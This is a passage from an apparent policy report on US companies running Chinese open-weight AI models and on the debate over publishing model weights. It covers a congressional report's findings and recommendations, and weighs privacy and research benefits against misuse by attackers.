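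The companies' answers show that outsiders can see little of this use. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Each day, the models help with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so sales figures would not have revealed this use.

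The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, but they are more worried about dependence on the models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, though it said most of the others would be easier to replace. The chairs compare this dependence to past reliance on Chinese telecom equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They add that software is harder to trace than equipment, because someone can rename a model and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

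Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is across the economy, and the chairs chose companies already known or likely to use Chinese models. But the report shows convincingly that the government can't currently find out which models American businesses are running.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. One is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Suppliers could omit or rename a model, but the public weights would help an inspector detect this. Light retraining changes most weights only slightly, so comparing a renamed file with the published original should usually reveal the connection. The identity tests described earlier would also work if the inspector could only send the model questions.

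The chairs also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models as an alternative. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). So the dispute in Washington is mostly about whose weights companies should download, and much less about whether developers should publish them.

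A contract ban would protect the buyers from hidden faults and sudden changes in licence terms. It would not stop attackers, because it would apply only to those who bid for federal contracts.

### Whether developers should publish weights

Privacy is a strong argument for open release. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to trust a developer's promise to delete patients' data, because the developer never receives any. Open weights also make customers less dependent on one supplier. An order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June could not cut off a hospital with its own copy.

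Open weights also help independent research. Gao and colleagues, for example, needed Meta's weights to audit companies selling access to Llama. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, such as organisations that can't easily obtain a restricted model like Mythos and whose old software rarely gets a security review.

Running a model outside the developer's servers also protects criminals. Anthropic detected and banned the attackers who used Claude Code in 2025, but no developer could have noticed them if they had run an open-weight model on rented chips. The House report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The Decoder reports that the UK's institute has warned of the risk of irreversible misuse.

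Supporters answer that a single release adds little when similar weights are already available. On Moonshot's test, for instance, an attacker would have done slightly better with DeepSeek's model than with K3.1 Pro. This argument is fair for one model, but every developer can make it in turn, and no single company is held responsible for the overall trend. Kimi's own score rose from 33% to 81% in about three months.

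A ban in one country would also have a limited effect, because the most capable open-weight models come from China and anyone can copy them. According to work that Ansari cites, restricting open weights without also governing hardware just moves the risk elsewhere. Hardware controls can slow the training of the next large model, but they can hardly stop someone from renting 24 chips to run an existing one.

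For small models, the benefits of openness seem clearly greater than the risks, as long as tests show that the models add little to what a web search can provide. The hard cases are the few models near the frontier. Their developers already tend to serve them for a week or two before publishing the weights, and the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in that time. A longer gap, perhaps two or three months for models that score highly on dangerous tasks, would let testers finish their work and give software companies time to fix the flaws these models can find. Moonshot and its competitors would lose some business by waiting, and Chinese developers would probably agree to wait only if Beijing required it.
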